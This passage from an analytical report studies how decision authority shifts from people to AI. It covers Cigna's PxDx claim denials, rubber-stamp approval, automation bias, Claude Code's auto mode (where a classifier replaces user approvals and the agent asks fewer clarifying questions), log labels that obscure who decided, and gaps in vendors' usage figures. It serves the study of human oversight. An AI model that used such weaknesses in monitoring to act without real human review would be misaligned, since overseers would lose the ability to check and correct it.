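The figure is an average over batches and doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each case for 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once. Some cases could have had a proper review while the rest had none, but the average limits how many:

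share of cases that took at least t seconds ≤ average time / t

If a real review takes at least a minute, no more than 2% of these cases can have had one. Another figure in ProPublica's report supports this conclusion independently of the 1.2 seconds. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending a minute on each would have taken more than 2,000 hours, but a full-time employee works roughly 330 hours in two months.

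Cigna's fullest reply to the 1.2-second figure is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. Cigna says the figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were right. It says doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial, and that they could work quickly because the policies already summarised the medical evidence. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denied that the system, known as PxDx, is an "algorithm".

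The defence has some merit. If a policy covers a test for only two diagnoses and the claim lists a third, a doctor can see the mismatch very quickly. But in that case the doctor is only checking a code against a decision that the people who wrote the policy had already made.

The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was medically necessary. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its doctors' approval met that requirement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument, holding that the plain language of the plan doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't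 establish how the doctors actually worked.

The order also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It removed three of the six plaintiffs from the rest of the suit because Cigna's files on them lacked a letter that, according to a Cigna medical officer, every PxDx denial produces. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Two claims survived, one for breach of Cigna's duty to manage the plans in its members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law.

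When the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* in August 2026, the California case had not reached a trial on whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by October 29 to let them represent other patients, that Cigna respond in January 2027, and that the plaintiffs reply in March. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the same Cigna witnesses are giving evidence for both cases.

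For other organisations, review time is best used to identify approvals that were too fast for a proper review. At about 240 words a minute, a 400-word AI summary of a claim takes about 100 seconds to read. A handler who approves the claim eight seconds after it first appears can't have read the summary. But a handler who takes ten minutes may have studied the file or been away from their desk.

A desk can also look at how review times are distributed. Wu and colleagues did this with completion times in their own survey, because a very short time can be a sign of careless answers. Times for respondents from social media and referrals fell into two overlapping groups, one fast and one slow. A statistical model put the dividing line at about 13 minutes, and the researchers discarded the 251 responses below it, about two thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed earlier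 checks.

Approval times at the claims desk might divide in the same way. A growing group of very fast approvals would be worth investigating, though it might consist of easy claims. To find out, the desk could compare how often handlers catch seeded errors when they decide quickly and when they decide slowly. It could also record which documents handlers open, since handlers who know they are being timed can wait before approving.

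### Recording a person's answer before showing the AI's

Some AI systems only advise, and the person writes the decision. There is then no proposal to approve, and a log that contains only the final decision can't show how much the advice influenced it. In a decide-first design, the person records an answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise it. Researchers measure the change with the weight of advice:

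weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a handler first values a freezer of spoiled food at $200, learns that the AI suggests $300, and settles on $280. The handler moved $80 of the $100 difference toward the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A handler who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. The measure is undefined when the first answer already matches the AI's.

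This is the same weight as in the delegation formula in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, with the handler's first answer as the reference. In that paper an organisation chooses the weight in advance, but here it finds out how much weight its staff actually give the AI.

For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent measure is how often people switch to the AI's answer. Suppose handlers record their own answers on 1,000 claims before seeing the AI's, and 900 match. On the other 100, they switch to the AI's answer 80 times. An ordinary log would show a 98% approval rate, but the first answers show that 90 of those percentage points are independent agreement and only eight are deference.

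A high weight of advice isn't necessarily a fault. If the handler and the AI make independent errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low, the most accurate weight is

best weight = handler's error² / (handler's error² + AI's error²)

where each error is the typical size of the mistake. If handlers are typically off by $60 and the AI by $30, the best weight is 3,600/4,500, or 0.8. The handler in the example would have been relying on the AI by the right amount.

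It matters more whether handlers give less weight to bad advice, and an organisation can test this by combining the decide-first design with seeded errors. Handlers who give an average weight of 0.8 to good advice and 0.2 to seeded errors are telling them apart, while those who give 0.8 to both are deferring without judging.

Experiments show that people's use of advice depends on where they think it came from. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same suggested figure, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when participants believed the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people.

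Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it, and experts are prone to it too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

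Making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce routine approval. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several designs for AI advice with 199 participants, including one in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. People were less likely to follow wrong advice when the design prompted them to think than when it simply showed a recommendation with an explanation. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may well choose a less effective one.

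The same finding complicates the use of decide-first as a measure. If deciding first makes handlers more independent, the measure understates how much they rely on the AI on an ordinary day, when its answer appears first. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Handlers may learn to enter a careless first answer because they know a better one is coming, which is the drop in effort that Athey, Bryan and Gans predicted.

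A practical compromise is for the desk to have handlers decide a random 5% of claims before seeing the AI's answer, then compare the final decisions on those claims with decisions on the rest. If handlers depart from the AI in 10% of the decide-first cases but 2% of the others, seeing the AI's answer first is changing about one decision in twelve.

### When a high approval rate reflects justified trust

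A high approval rate is not necessarily bad. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred claims, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its proposals. A person who has watched it handle thousands of similar claims correctly has good reason to check the next one less closely. Overruling it can also do harm. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that where the AI alone did better than people alone, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone.

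An organisation that gives this explanation for its approval rate can test it. If it is right, a fresh review of approved claims should find few errors, even among the unusual and expensive ones. The approval rate should fall when the AI gets worse, for instance after a faulty update, and reviewers should spend longer on difficult cases than on easy ones. In a decide-first sample, most of the reviewers' first answers should match the AI's. Reviewers should also stop most seeded errors that could do serious damage, even if they let minor ones through.

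The evidence on coding agents is mixed. Most commands are probably harmless, so trusting them is usually sensible. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command whose danger was plain from its text, and a good record on earlier commands doesn't justify that. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If approval followed a sober view of the risks, developers who knew of problems would be less likely to skip close review. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, but people who trust agents with more kinds of work may also see more go wrong.

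*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. These causes would leave identical entries in an approval log but produce different results in a seeded test, at least for errors that an attentive person could spot.

Handlers can also be right to trust the AI without being the ones who decide. Suppose a fresh review finds the AI right on 99.5% of claims, while handlers stop only 5% of seeded errors. The trust is well founded, and customers may be getting better decisions than before. But the handlers have formal authority and almost no real authority, so a log that names them as the decision-makers is misleading. The insurer could openly give the AI a standing permission for these claims and move the handlers to claims where they still catch mistakes.

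## Telling a real shift from a change in users, work or settings

Suppose the imaginary insurer counts the decisions of its programmers and its claims desk together, and finds that AI made 28% of them in March and 40% in September. People may have handed over decisions they used to make. But the figure would also rise if the insurer handled more claims and wrote less software, hired people who delegate more, or installed a software update that changed how approvals are labelled.

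### Separating the mix of work from behaviour

AI's overall share of decisions is a weighted average:

AI's overall share = sum over kinds of work of (share of all decisions × AI's share within that kind)

In March, coding accounts for 80% of the insurer's decisions and claims for 20%. Two quite different changes lead from 28% to 40%:

| | Coding, share of all decisions | AI's share within coding | Claims, share of all decisions | AI's share within claims | AI's overall share |
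|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| September, if only the mix changes | 50% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| September, if only behaviour changes | 80% | 35% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, people delegate no more than before on either kind of work, so the whole rise comes from a change in the mix of work. In the third row, programmers have handed 15% of coding decisions over to AI.

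Usually both things change at once. The insurer can then split the total as follows:

mix effect = sum of (change in a kind's share of decisions × AI's average share within it)

behaviour effect = sum of (change in AI's share within a kind × that kind's average share of decisions)

Each average is halfway between the March and September figures. If the mix becomes even and AI's share of coding decisions also rises to 35%, the overall share reaches 47.5%. By the formulas, mix and behaviour each account for 9.75 points of the 19.5-point rise. Without the averages, the split would depend on which change the analyst applied first.

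The split depends on which decisions are counted. Say the desk settles 2,000 claims a month. At first AI handles 500 of them and decides 300, and later it handles 1,500 and decides 900. If the insurer counts only the claims that AI handled, AI's share of claim decisions stays at 60% and the growth looks like a mix effect. If it counts all 2,000, the share rises from 15% to 45%, which is a large transfer from people to AI. The total should therefore come from the workflow log and include the cases that people handled alone.

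Broad categories cause the opposite error. If a storm brings in hundreds of simple food claims and AI settles most of them, its share within "claims" rises even though the handlers treat each type of claim as before. Splitting claims into simple and disputed ones would reveal this but leave fewer cases in each group. The same formulas work with groups of users in place of kinds of work.

### Claude Code compared with chat

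Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index splits a difference in autonomy this way, though it compares products rather than dates. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher on the 1-to-5 autonomy score than conversations in chat and Cowork. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest to differences in what they produce with each product. Blog posts are a clear example of people delegating more on the same task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

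The choice of model explains at most some of the gap. Opus, one of the more capable models, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the other conversations. But among conversations that used the Sonnet model, the gap was still 0.26 points.

Neither comparison holds the users constant. People who choose Claude Code may delegate more in any product, so a firm that moves its staff there from chat shouldn't assume that each person's score will rise by two thirds of 0.37. Work moving between products can also distort the trend for a single product. According to The Decoder, coding was shifting from Claude's chat service to the API in early 2026, and Claude Code made up a growing share of the API's traffic. If coding involves more autonomy than other chat use, the chat average falls as coding leaves, even though the same people may be delegating just as much elsewhere.

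The mix of work within Claude Code also changed quickly. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. How much this could change a measure of delegation depends on how much AI's share of decisions differs between kinds of work. For example, if AI made 25% of the planning decisions in fixing code and 45% in the work that replaced it (invented figures), its average share would rise by 2.8 percentage points with no change in behaviour within either kind of work.

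Usage also varies with the calendar. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a seven-day sample, so the choice of week could affect the results. Anthropic now samples continuously, which is better but makes comparisons with the older editions less reliable.

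### New users and the longest runs

New users alone could have caused the drop in the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length after mid-January 2026, when the user base was doubling. If new users ran as many turns as existing users but none of the very long ones, the overall 99.9th percentile would equal the existing users' 99.8th. The published figure would then fall even if existing users hadn't changed their habits. Recalculating it for accounts opened before January would test this explanation.

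An influx of new users can even lower the average while every group delegates more. Suppose the rates of automatic approval in Anthropic's February study were exactly 20% of sessions for newer users and 40% for experienced ones, and each group accounted for half of all sessions. The average would be 30%. If newer users then grew to three quarters of sessions and the rates rose to 22% and 44%, the average would fall to 27.5%.

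The difference between new and experienced users may arise because people who approve automatically from the start are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

### The change of default in August 2026

Auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, arrived in stages. The dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and from later announcements and documentation:

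| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24, 2026 | Preview on the Team plan, for users who switch it on |
| July 10, 2026 | Available to all Claude Code users, still optional |
| August 14, 2026 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Version 2.1.283 onwards | Default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan |
| Late October 2026 | Start of the rollout as the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

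Even the August change did not reach everyone on the same day, because the new default requires software version 2.1.228 or later (2.1.233 on Windows). An organisation should therefore date each user's change from their first session that started in auto mode.

From that session on, most of the user's approvals disappear from the record. The remaining prompts come mainly from rules that require Claude Code to ask and from sessions where the classifier has blocked so many actions that Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users may well reject a larger share of these unusual cases, and an analyst could mistake the higher rejection rate for greater care.

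The cause of a shift is hard to find in the log. According to Anthropic's guide to monitoring Claude Code, the label "config" covers every action that the software decided without a prompt, whether because of the current mode, a rule the user wrote, the employer's policy or the tool being harmless. The entry doesn't show which of these applied. A separate event records each change of mode during a session, so there is no such event for a session that starts in auto mode and stays there. To tell the new default from a rule it set, an employer has to keep its own record of the starting mode and where that setting came from.

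Whether the change transferred decisions depends on the kind of decision. It transferred formal authority over individual commands. The user used to have the right to refuse each command before it ran, and now the classifier approves or blocks most of those that carry any risk. Auto mode allows ordinary edits to files in the working folder without consulting the classifier. Anthropic's March announcement said that "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf".

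Much less real authority may have moved. If users stopped about the same share of dangerous commands as the paid testers, who stopped 13.6%, most had little control left to lose, though a user who read every prompt lost a great deal. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission prompts bypassed, and users who moved from that mode to auto mode gained a check, because the classifier reviews their commands. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so the classifier checks commands that previously ran unchecked.

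Most command approvals concern how the agent does its work, but auto mode also changes something that has more bearing on who decides what the work should be. According to Anthropic's documentation, it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's prompt or an instruction file relies on such questions. If Claude now chooses between approaches that it used to put to the user, planning decisions have shifted to Claude along with the permissions. Comparing the same users' share of planning decisions before and after the switch to auto mode, on the same kinds of work, would test this.

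The staged rollout makes a better comparison possible, because business customers on the Enterprise plan and API users kept manual approval as the default for some weeks after August 14:

effect of the default = change among users who received it − change among users who did not

If AI's share of planning decisions rose from 30% to 36% in the first group and from 30% to 32% in the second, the estimate would be four percentage points. This assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which data from the months before August can help to check. The estimate also has to be adjusted for Enterprise users who had already switched auto mode on. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still start in manual mode, so they could serve as a comparison for longer, although their work is probably unusual.

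### Smaller breaks in the log

Some sudden changes in telemetry come only from changes in how events are labeled. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded certain failed permission requests as user rejections, and it now records them under "config". If 60 of the 300 rejections in 10,000 requests had been such failures, the user rejection rate would fall from 3% to about 2.4% on the day of the update. Version 2.1.222 corrected the labels that link costs to outside tools, and Anthropic warns that dashboards that add up these costs will "show a step down".

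The meaning of a label can also depend on how people run the software. Suppose a user clicks "don't ask again" for a command that the agent then runs 1,000 times. In an ordinary terminal session, the log records the first approval under the user and the rest under "config". In a session that another program controls, it records all 1,000 under the user. A firm that moved its agents from terminals into its own software could therefore appear to have greatly increased human approval, even though people clicked no more than before.

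### Panels, fixed cases and overlaps

A fixed panel follows the same people over time, so changes in who is counted don't affect the result. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed individual employees as they adopted new AI tools and found that their output rose. The company was also hiring for a smaller share of junior technical jobs, so a company-wide average would have mixed the effect of the tools with that of the new hires. The same design works for decisions as well as output, but it misses changes that come through recruitment. If careful handlers retire and their replacements approve everything, the panel may show no shift while customers experience one, so the insurer should publish the panel's figure next to the figure for all staff.

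The desk can also hold the cases constant, as a price index does with a fixed basket of goods. It might choose five kinds of claim, such as food claims under $300 with a receipt, and keep each kind's weight the same from month to month. With the March weights of 80% and 20%, the insurer's score would have stayed at 28% in the September example where only the mix changed. The insurer should update the basket occasionally as new kinds of work appear, and calculate one month's score with both the old and new versions.

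Any change of tool needs an overlap period like that month. If the old classifier attributes 28% of the decisions in a set of sessions to AI and the new one attributes 33%, the five-point difference comes from the change of classifier, and the insurer should measure it for each kind of work before joining the two series. Overlap takes more planning when a setting changes, because a session can't run in two modes at once. The insurer could keep a randomly chosen tenth of its users on the old setting for a month, if that setting is safe enough to keep.

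### A control chart for the claims desk

Even with users, cases and settings held constant, AI's share will vary from week to week. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the measure with limits that chance alone would seldom cross:

limits = average ± 3 × √(average × (1 − average) / number of cases)

If the desk handles 400 comparable claims a week and AI normally decides 60% of them, the limits are about 52.7% and 67.3%. A week would fall outside them by chance roughly once every 370 weeks, or seven years.

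With such wide limits, small changes take longer to detect. A jump to 75% would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week, but a rise to 64% has only about a one in twelve chance of crossing it each week. A common remedy is to add a second rule that raises an alarm when eight weeks in a row fall on the same side of the average. After a rise to 64%, there is about a two in three chance that the next eight weeks would all be above 60%. With both rules, a single chart gives a false alarm about once every three years. A desk with twenty charts would get one roughly every two months, which is a reason to keep few charts and to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

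These rates assume that cases are independent, but one storm can produce a hundred similar claims. So the desk should check the limits against the variation in its own data over several stable months and widen them if necessary. It also needs a separate chart for each kind of work, because a change in the mix of work could set off an alarm on a chart of the total.

Charts of this type will not show a shift in the rare decisions that matter most. Suppose five of the desk's 2,000 monthly claims involve refusing a customer for fraud. If AI took over all five, its overall share would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the rules reserve these decisions for people, the desk should investigate the first one that AI settles. If the rules let AI settle some of them, the desk can count those separately. If AI usually settles two a quarter, chance alone would produce six or more in only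 about one quarter in 60.

### When to declare a shift

No single signal is enough except a change in the formal right to decide, so the rule has to combine several. All of the comparisons below are between the same people on the same kinds of case:

| What the records show | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| A new permission lets AI settle consequential cases that people used to settle, and AI uses it | Formal authority has shifted |
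| AI's share of decisions sets off the control chart, no change of tool or label explains it, and people catch fewer seeded errors or defer more to the AI's wrong answers | Real authority has shifted |
| People still approve every case, but their catch rate on equally difficult seeded errors has clearly fallen | Real authority has shifted, although the log of decisions looks the same |
| AI's share rises overall but not within any kind of work | The mix has changed; report the rise, but not as a change in behaviour |
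| Approvals disappear when the software changes | Formal authority over those approvals has shifted; treat the series as broken and test for any wider shift |
| Only token counts, run lengths or the approval rate change | No shift established; read some of the cases |

The third row takes the most time to assess. With 100 seeded errors a quarter, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% is unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 52% could easily be.

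How precisely the insurer can date a shift depends on the evidence. A permission takes effect at a recorded time. For a gradual rise on a control chart, the start of the run of high weeks is a better estimate than the alarm, which may come two months later. If the seeded tests alone reveal the change, the insurer knows only that it happened between the last normal result and the first bad one, and it should review the claims that handlers approved in between.

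## What vendors' published figures leave out

An insurer can use its own records to investigate a suspected shift, but anyone who asks whether people in general are leaving more decisions to AI has to rely largely on figures from the companies that sell it. Those companies see AI use on a scale nobody else can match. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) drew on hundreds of millions of queries to Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity. Wu and colleagues' survey covered 203 developers, who could report only what they remembered doing.

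Several vendors also explain how they produced their figures and what might be wrong with them. OpenAI's study of Codex includes the instructions given to its classifiers, and Anthropic lists six limitations of its February 2026 study of agents. Readers know about most of the following gaps only because a vendor disclosed them.

### What a provider can't see

A provider sees only the use of its own models. If a bank writes code with Claude but approves loans with another company's model, Anthropic sees only the code. OpenRouter sees use across providers because it passes customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. But OpenRouter can't see the use of models that companies run on their own computers. Stein notes that existing studies of usage focus on American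 platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones.

These gaps could make the published figures too high or too low. But organisations have a reason to keep sensitive decisions on their own machines, so the missing use may well include a disproportionate number of serious decisions.

Even within its own traffic, a provider often can't tell which requests belong to the same job. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so its February study scored individual tool calls and couldn't measure what share of jobs ended in an irreversible action.

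Other gaps in the data make AI look more autonomous than it is, because Anthropic can't see checks that a customer's staff make later or tell a real trade from a simulated one. But its classifier tends to overestimate human involvement, which makes AI look less autonomous. These errors have different causes, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Samples that favour coding and miss rare uses

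Anthropic sampled its API traffic by tool call, so a job that takes 100 calls counts five times as much as one that takes 20. If, hypothetically, every coding job took 100 calls and every other job took 20, coding could account for half of all calls but only a sixth of the jobs. In the actual sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Programmers can undo most edits to code, so the extra weight on coding probably makes agents' work as a whole look less consequential than it is.

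Weighting by volume also lets a single customer move a trend. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI*, the web version of the same study, a jump in tool use in May 2025 came mostly from one large account.

A tool's share of AI usage can vary greatly depending on whether each token or each person counts equally. Using OpenAI's data on engineers at its business customers, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 88.3% of the combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. For the average engineer, Codex's share was only 26.8%, because many engineers didn't use it at all and those who did used it heavily. Among legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The share of all tokens is the better guide to how much AI output now comes from agents, and the per-person average is the better guide to how far the typical person has changed tools.

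Privacy rules remove some uses altogether. Anthropic's software drops any group of similar tool calls that contains too few calls or too few customers, because describing a group with only one customer could reveal that customer's business. Anthropic acknowledges that tasks only a few customers give to Claude won't appear in its analysis.

Serious decisions may be especially likely to fall below such a threshold. Thousands of companies might use agents to edit code while only three use them to refuse disability claims. If each of those three refused 5,000 claims a month, that would affect 15,000 people a month, but Anthropic's chart of risk and autonomy might not show the refusals. They might still count towards overall totals, such as the share of irreversible actions, but readers wouldn't learn that those totals included refused disability claims.

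A vendor could reduce this problem without exposing anyone. It could combine all the dropped groups into one group with many customers, then publish that group's size and its average scores for risk and autonomy. If its average risk were 5 and the average elsewhere were 2, readers would know that the dropped uses were riskier on average than the published ones.

Some studies also exclude whole classes of user. Yang and colleagues left out Comet's enterprise and government users, as well as people who opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. They classed 30% of the remaining agent queries as professional, but that figure doesn't show what happens when a large employer deploys the agent. OpenAI estimated the difficulty of requests only for individual accounts that allowed training on their data. People who handle confidential files are probably less likely to allow that.

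### Sessions with nobody present

Anthropic's finding that people make about 70% of planning decisions in Claude Code applies only to interactive sessions. Anthropic excluded sessions in which a user submits a single prompt from the command line and leaves Claude to finish, and sessions run through its software development kits. It explains that much of this use is automated and that it can't see the whole session even when a person is involved. It calls the excluded use "a substantial share of activity", but the main report gives no percentage. OpenAI also left automated batches out of its figures for how long Codex runs.

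The exclusion is reasonable in a study of how people and agents work together, but it removes sessions in which nobody is there to make decisions once work begins. People's share across all sessions is therefore probably below 70%, though somebody may have settled every important question when writing the instructions.

Excluding automated sessions distorts trends even more. Suppose that people make 30% of the planning decisions in automated sessions, compared with the published 70% in interactive ones, and that every session contains the same number of decisions. If a quarter of sessions are automated, people's overall share is 60%. If half are automated, the overall share falls to 50%, but the published figure stays at 70% because it covers only interactive sessions.

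People are also likely to hand over decisions through automation. A claims manager might begin by discussing each refusal with an agent, find that she accepts nearly everything it proposes, and then schedule it to run every night without her. Her sessions would disappear from the sample once she stopped supervising the agent. The published human share could even rise, because the sessions that disappear may be those in which people contributed least. Anthropic says that developing a way to measure non-interactive use is a priority.

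### Figures that change between editions

Anthropic's Economic Index distinguishes automation, in which people hand Claude a task with little further input, from more collaborative use, which it calls augmentation. Its January 2026 edition reports that automation made up 41% of sampled Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 42% in March, 49% in August and 45% in November. Automation was two percentage points ahead of augmentation in August but seven behind in November.

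Anthropic sees a slow rise over the year in how often people hand tasks over to AI, and that may be right. But each sample covered only seven days, and the fall from August to November was as large as the net rise from January to November. Someone who read only the August result might have concluded that people had begun to hand over most of their tasks.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic switched to continuous sampling and reported chat together with Cowork. Combining the two products could change an average even if usage within each stayed the same. Changes to a product's default settings can also make figures from before and after the change incomparable.

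Perplexity's researchers avoided one such break by ending their Comet sample on October 22, 2025, the day before a major update to the agent began reaching users. Their findings therefore describe an agent that Perplexity replaced within weeks.

### What each company counts

Vendors also use similar words for different things. OpenAI describes Codex use as "delegated production", meaning that people ask the agent to do work and not only to give advice. Perplexity's second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), measures autonomy by how much work the machine does on its own. It looked at cases where the same user had typed nearly identical first requests into two Perplexity products, the Computer agent and the Search service. Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds.

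| Study | What it counts | What it treats as agentic or autonomous | Evidence about decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues, on OpenAI's Codex | Users, turns, output tokens and hours of agent work | Use of Codex, as opposed to ChatGPT | None directly |
| Yang and colleagues, on Perplexity's Comet | Users and queries | Queries in which the agent controls the browser or acts in another application | Separates searching for a product from buying it, but not who chose the product |
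| Yang and colleagues, on Perplexity's Computer | Sessions and minutes of machine work | Work the machine does without the user | Some, from approval requests and user stops |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, on OpenRouter | Requests and tokens | Signs such as a request that ends in a tool call | None |
| Anthropic, on Claude Code | Planning and execution decisions | Claude's share of those decisions | Direct, but only for interactive sessions |

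Definitions of agentic use differ even for an ordinary web search. OpenRouter's measure includes calls to a search tool, but the Comet study doesn't count a search as agentic because it changes nothing outside the conversation. OpenAI classifies by product. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, so a definition based on tool use would exclude about 40% of Codex turns and include some ChatGPT turns. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy for this reason.

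Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request to a language model is now part of an "agent-like loop". Their data, mainly token shares and average lengths, don't establish this. If requests that end in a tool call averaged 20,000 tokens and all others averaged 2,000, tool-call requests could account for half of all tokens but only one request in eleven. The researchers also had no access to the text of any request, so they couldn't have distinguished an agent refusing a claim from one checking the weather.

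The Computer study comes closer to measuring decisions. Yang, the lead author, reports in an article about the study, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, that Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions and asked an open clarifying question in 16.9%. These requests return some choices to the user, but they don't show how carefully the user considered them.

Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions, which Yang takes as a sign that people largely trust Computer to finish. Computer ran nearly 50 times as long, so the share of sessions that users stopped per minute of machine work was roughly 40 times lower for Computer. Trust would explain the difference, but users may also have been doing something else while Computer ran.

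Anthropic's January edition also cites Microsoft research that links educational use of AI to lower national incomes and leisure use to higher ones. This research shows what people use AI for, but not whether the user or the AI makes the decisions.

### Commercial interest

A company that sells agents benefits if customers believe that others already trust agents with long, difficult work. It also benefits if customers and lawmakers believe that people remain in control. A vendor's commercial interest therefore doesn't show which way its figures are likely to be wrong.

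In its February study, Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also concludes that experienced users still appear to monitor their agents, and it advises against rules requiring people to approve every action. The company's later experiment with paid testers gives that advice some support, but such rules would also make its product slower to use.

Every author of the Codex study worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors who also hold university posts. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that Perplexity supplied the data for the Computer study, owns both of the products it compares and employs three of its four authors. It adds that none of this makes the numbers wrong. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which co-wrote the OpenRouter study, promotes the study in its *State of AI*, predicting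 that "the winners will be those who capitalize on this shift" towards agents.

Vendors do sometimes publish inconvenient results, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its estimate of human involvement was an upper bound.

A good way to judge a study is to ask whether any result would have counted against the vendor. Anthropic favourably interpreted both the fall in interventions by its own staff and the rise in interruptions by experienced customers. Selective publication is harder to detect, because readers see only the studies a company chose to release. If a company promised to publish the same measure every six months, readers would at least notice if one were missing.

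### How to check a vendor's figure

Seven questions cover most of these problems:

1. Which products, customers and kinds of session does the figure leave out, and does it include automated ones?
2. Does it count tokens, calls, turns, sessions, people or decisions?
3. Does each person count equally, or could one heavy user move the result?
4. How much did privacy rules remove?
5. Who or what labelled the data, and what happened when the text didn't settle the answer?
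6. Have the product, the sample or the classifier changed since the last edition?
7. Would the figure change if people kept approving the AI's work but stopped checking it?

Many published usage figures don't show who makes the decisions. OpenAI reports, for example, that its staff generate 99.8% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. That figure could be the same whether staff checked all of Codex's work or none of it.

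A vendor can also make its figures more credible by publishing the exact wording of its classifiers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Publishing the classifiers' results on public data would help further. Anthropic has already run some of its classifiers on sessions from SWE-chat to provide examples for its report. If it also published the decision classifier's answer for each public session, anyone could compare those answers with the transcripts.

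Outsiders also need access to samples of private sessions, because people who publish their sessions aren't typical users. A vendor could ask some users for permission to show their sessions to independent raters. Perplexity has more to do, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gave its Comet browser the highest autonomy rating of any product it covered but found no documented third-party testing of it.

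The most convincing check would compare a vendor's labels with its customers' records. OpenAI did this on a small scale by comparing its classifier's predictions about employees' work with their job titles. The classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers, but telling engineers from sales staff is much easier than telling who made a decision.

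An insurer and its AI provider could apply the same method to approvals. Suppose the provider's classifier labels 730 of 1,000 payments as approved by a person, but the insurer's workflow log records only 600 approvals. At least 130 of the labels must then be wrong, and the provider could look for the cause in those cases before publishing a figure for claims work.

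## Designing a log that records who decided

An insurer can correct its AI provider's labels only if its own records accurately show who made each decision. Most logs record what software did, so analysts have to work out later on whose authority it acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs don't in general contain enough information to determine this. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, so they have an interest in better logs, but anyone can check their proof.

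### Identical logs, different authority

Mishra and Sharad define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. The imaginary claims desk's standing permission to pay food claims up to $300 is one example. They consider logs that contain three kinds of information:
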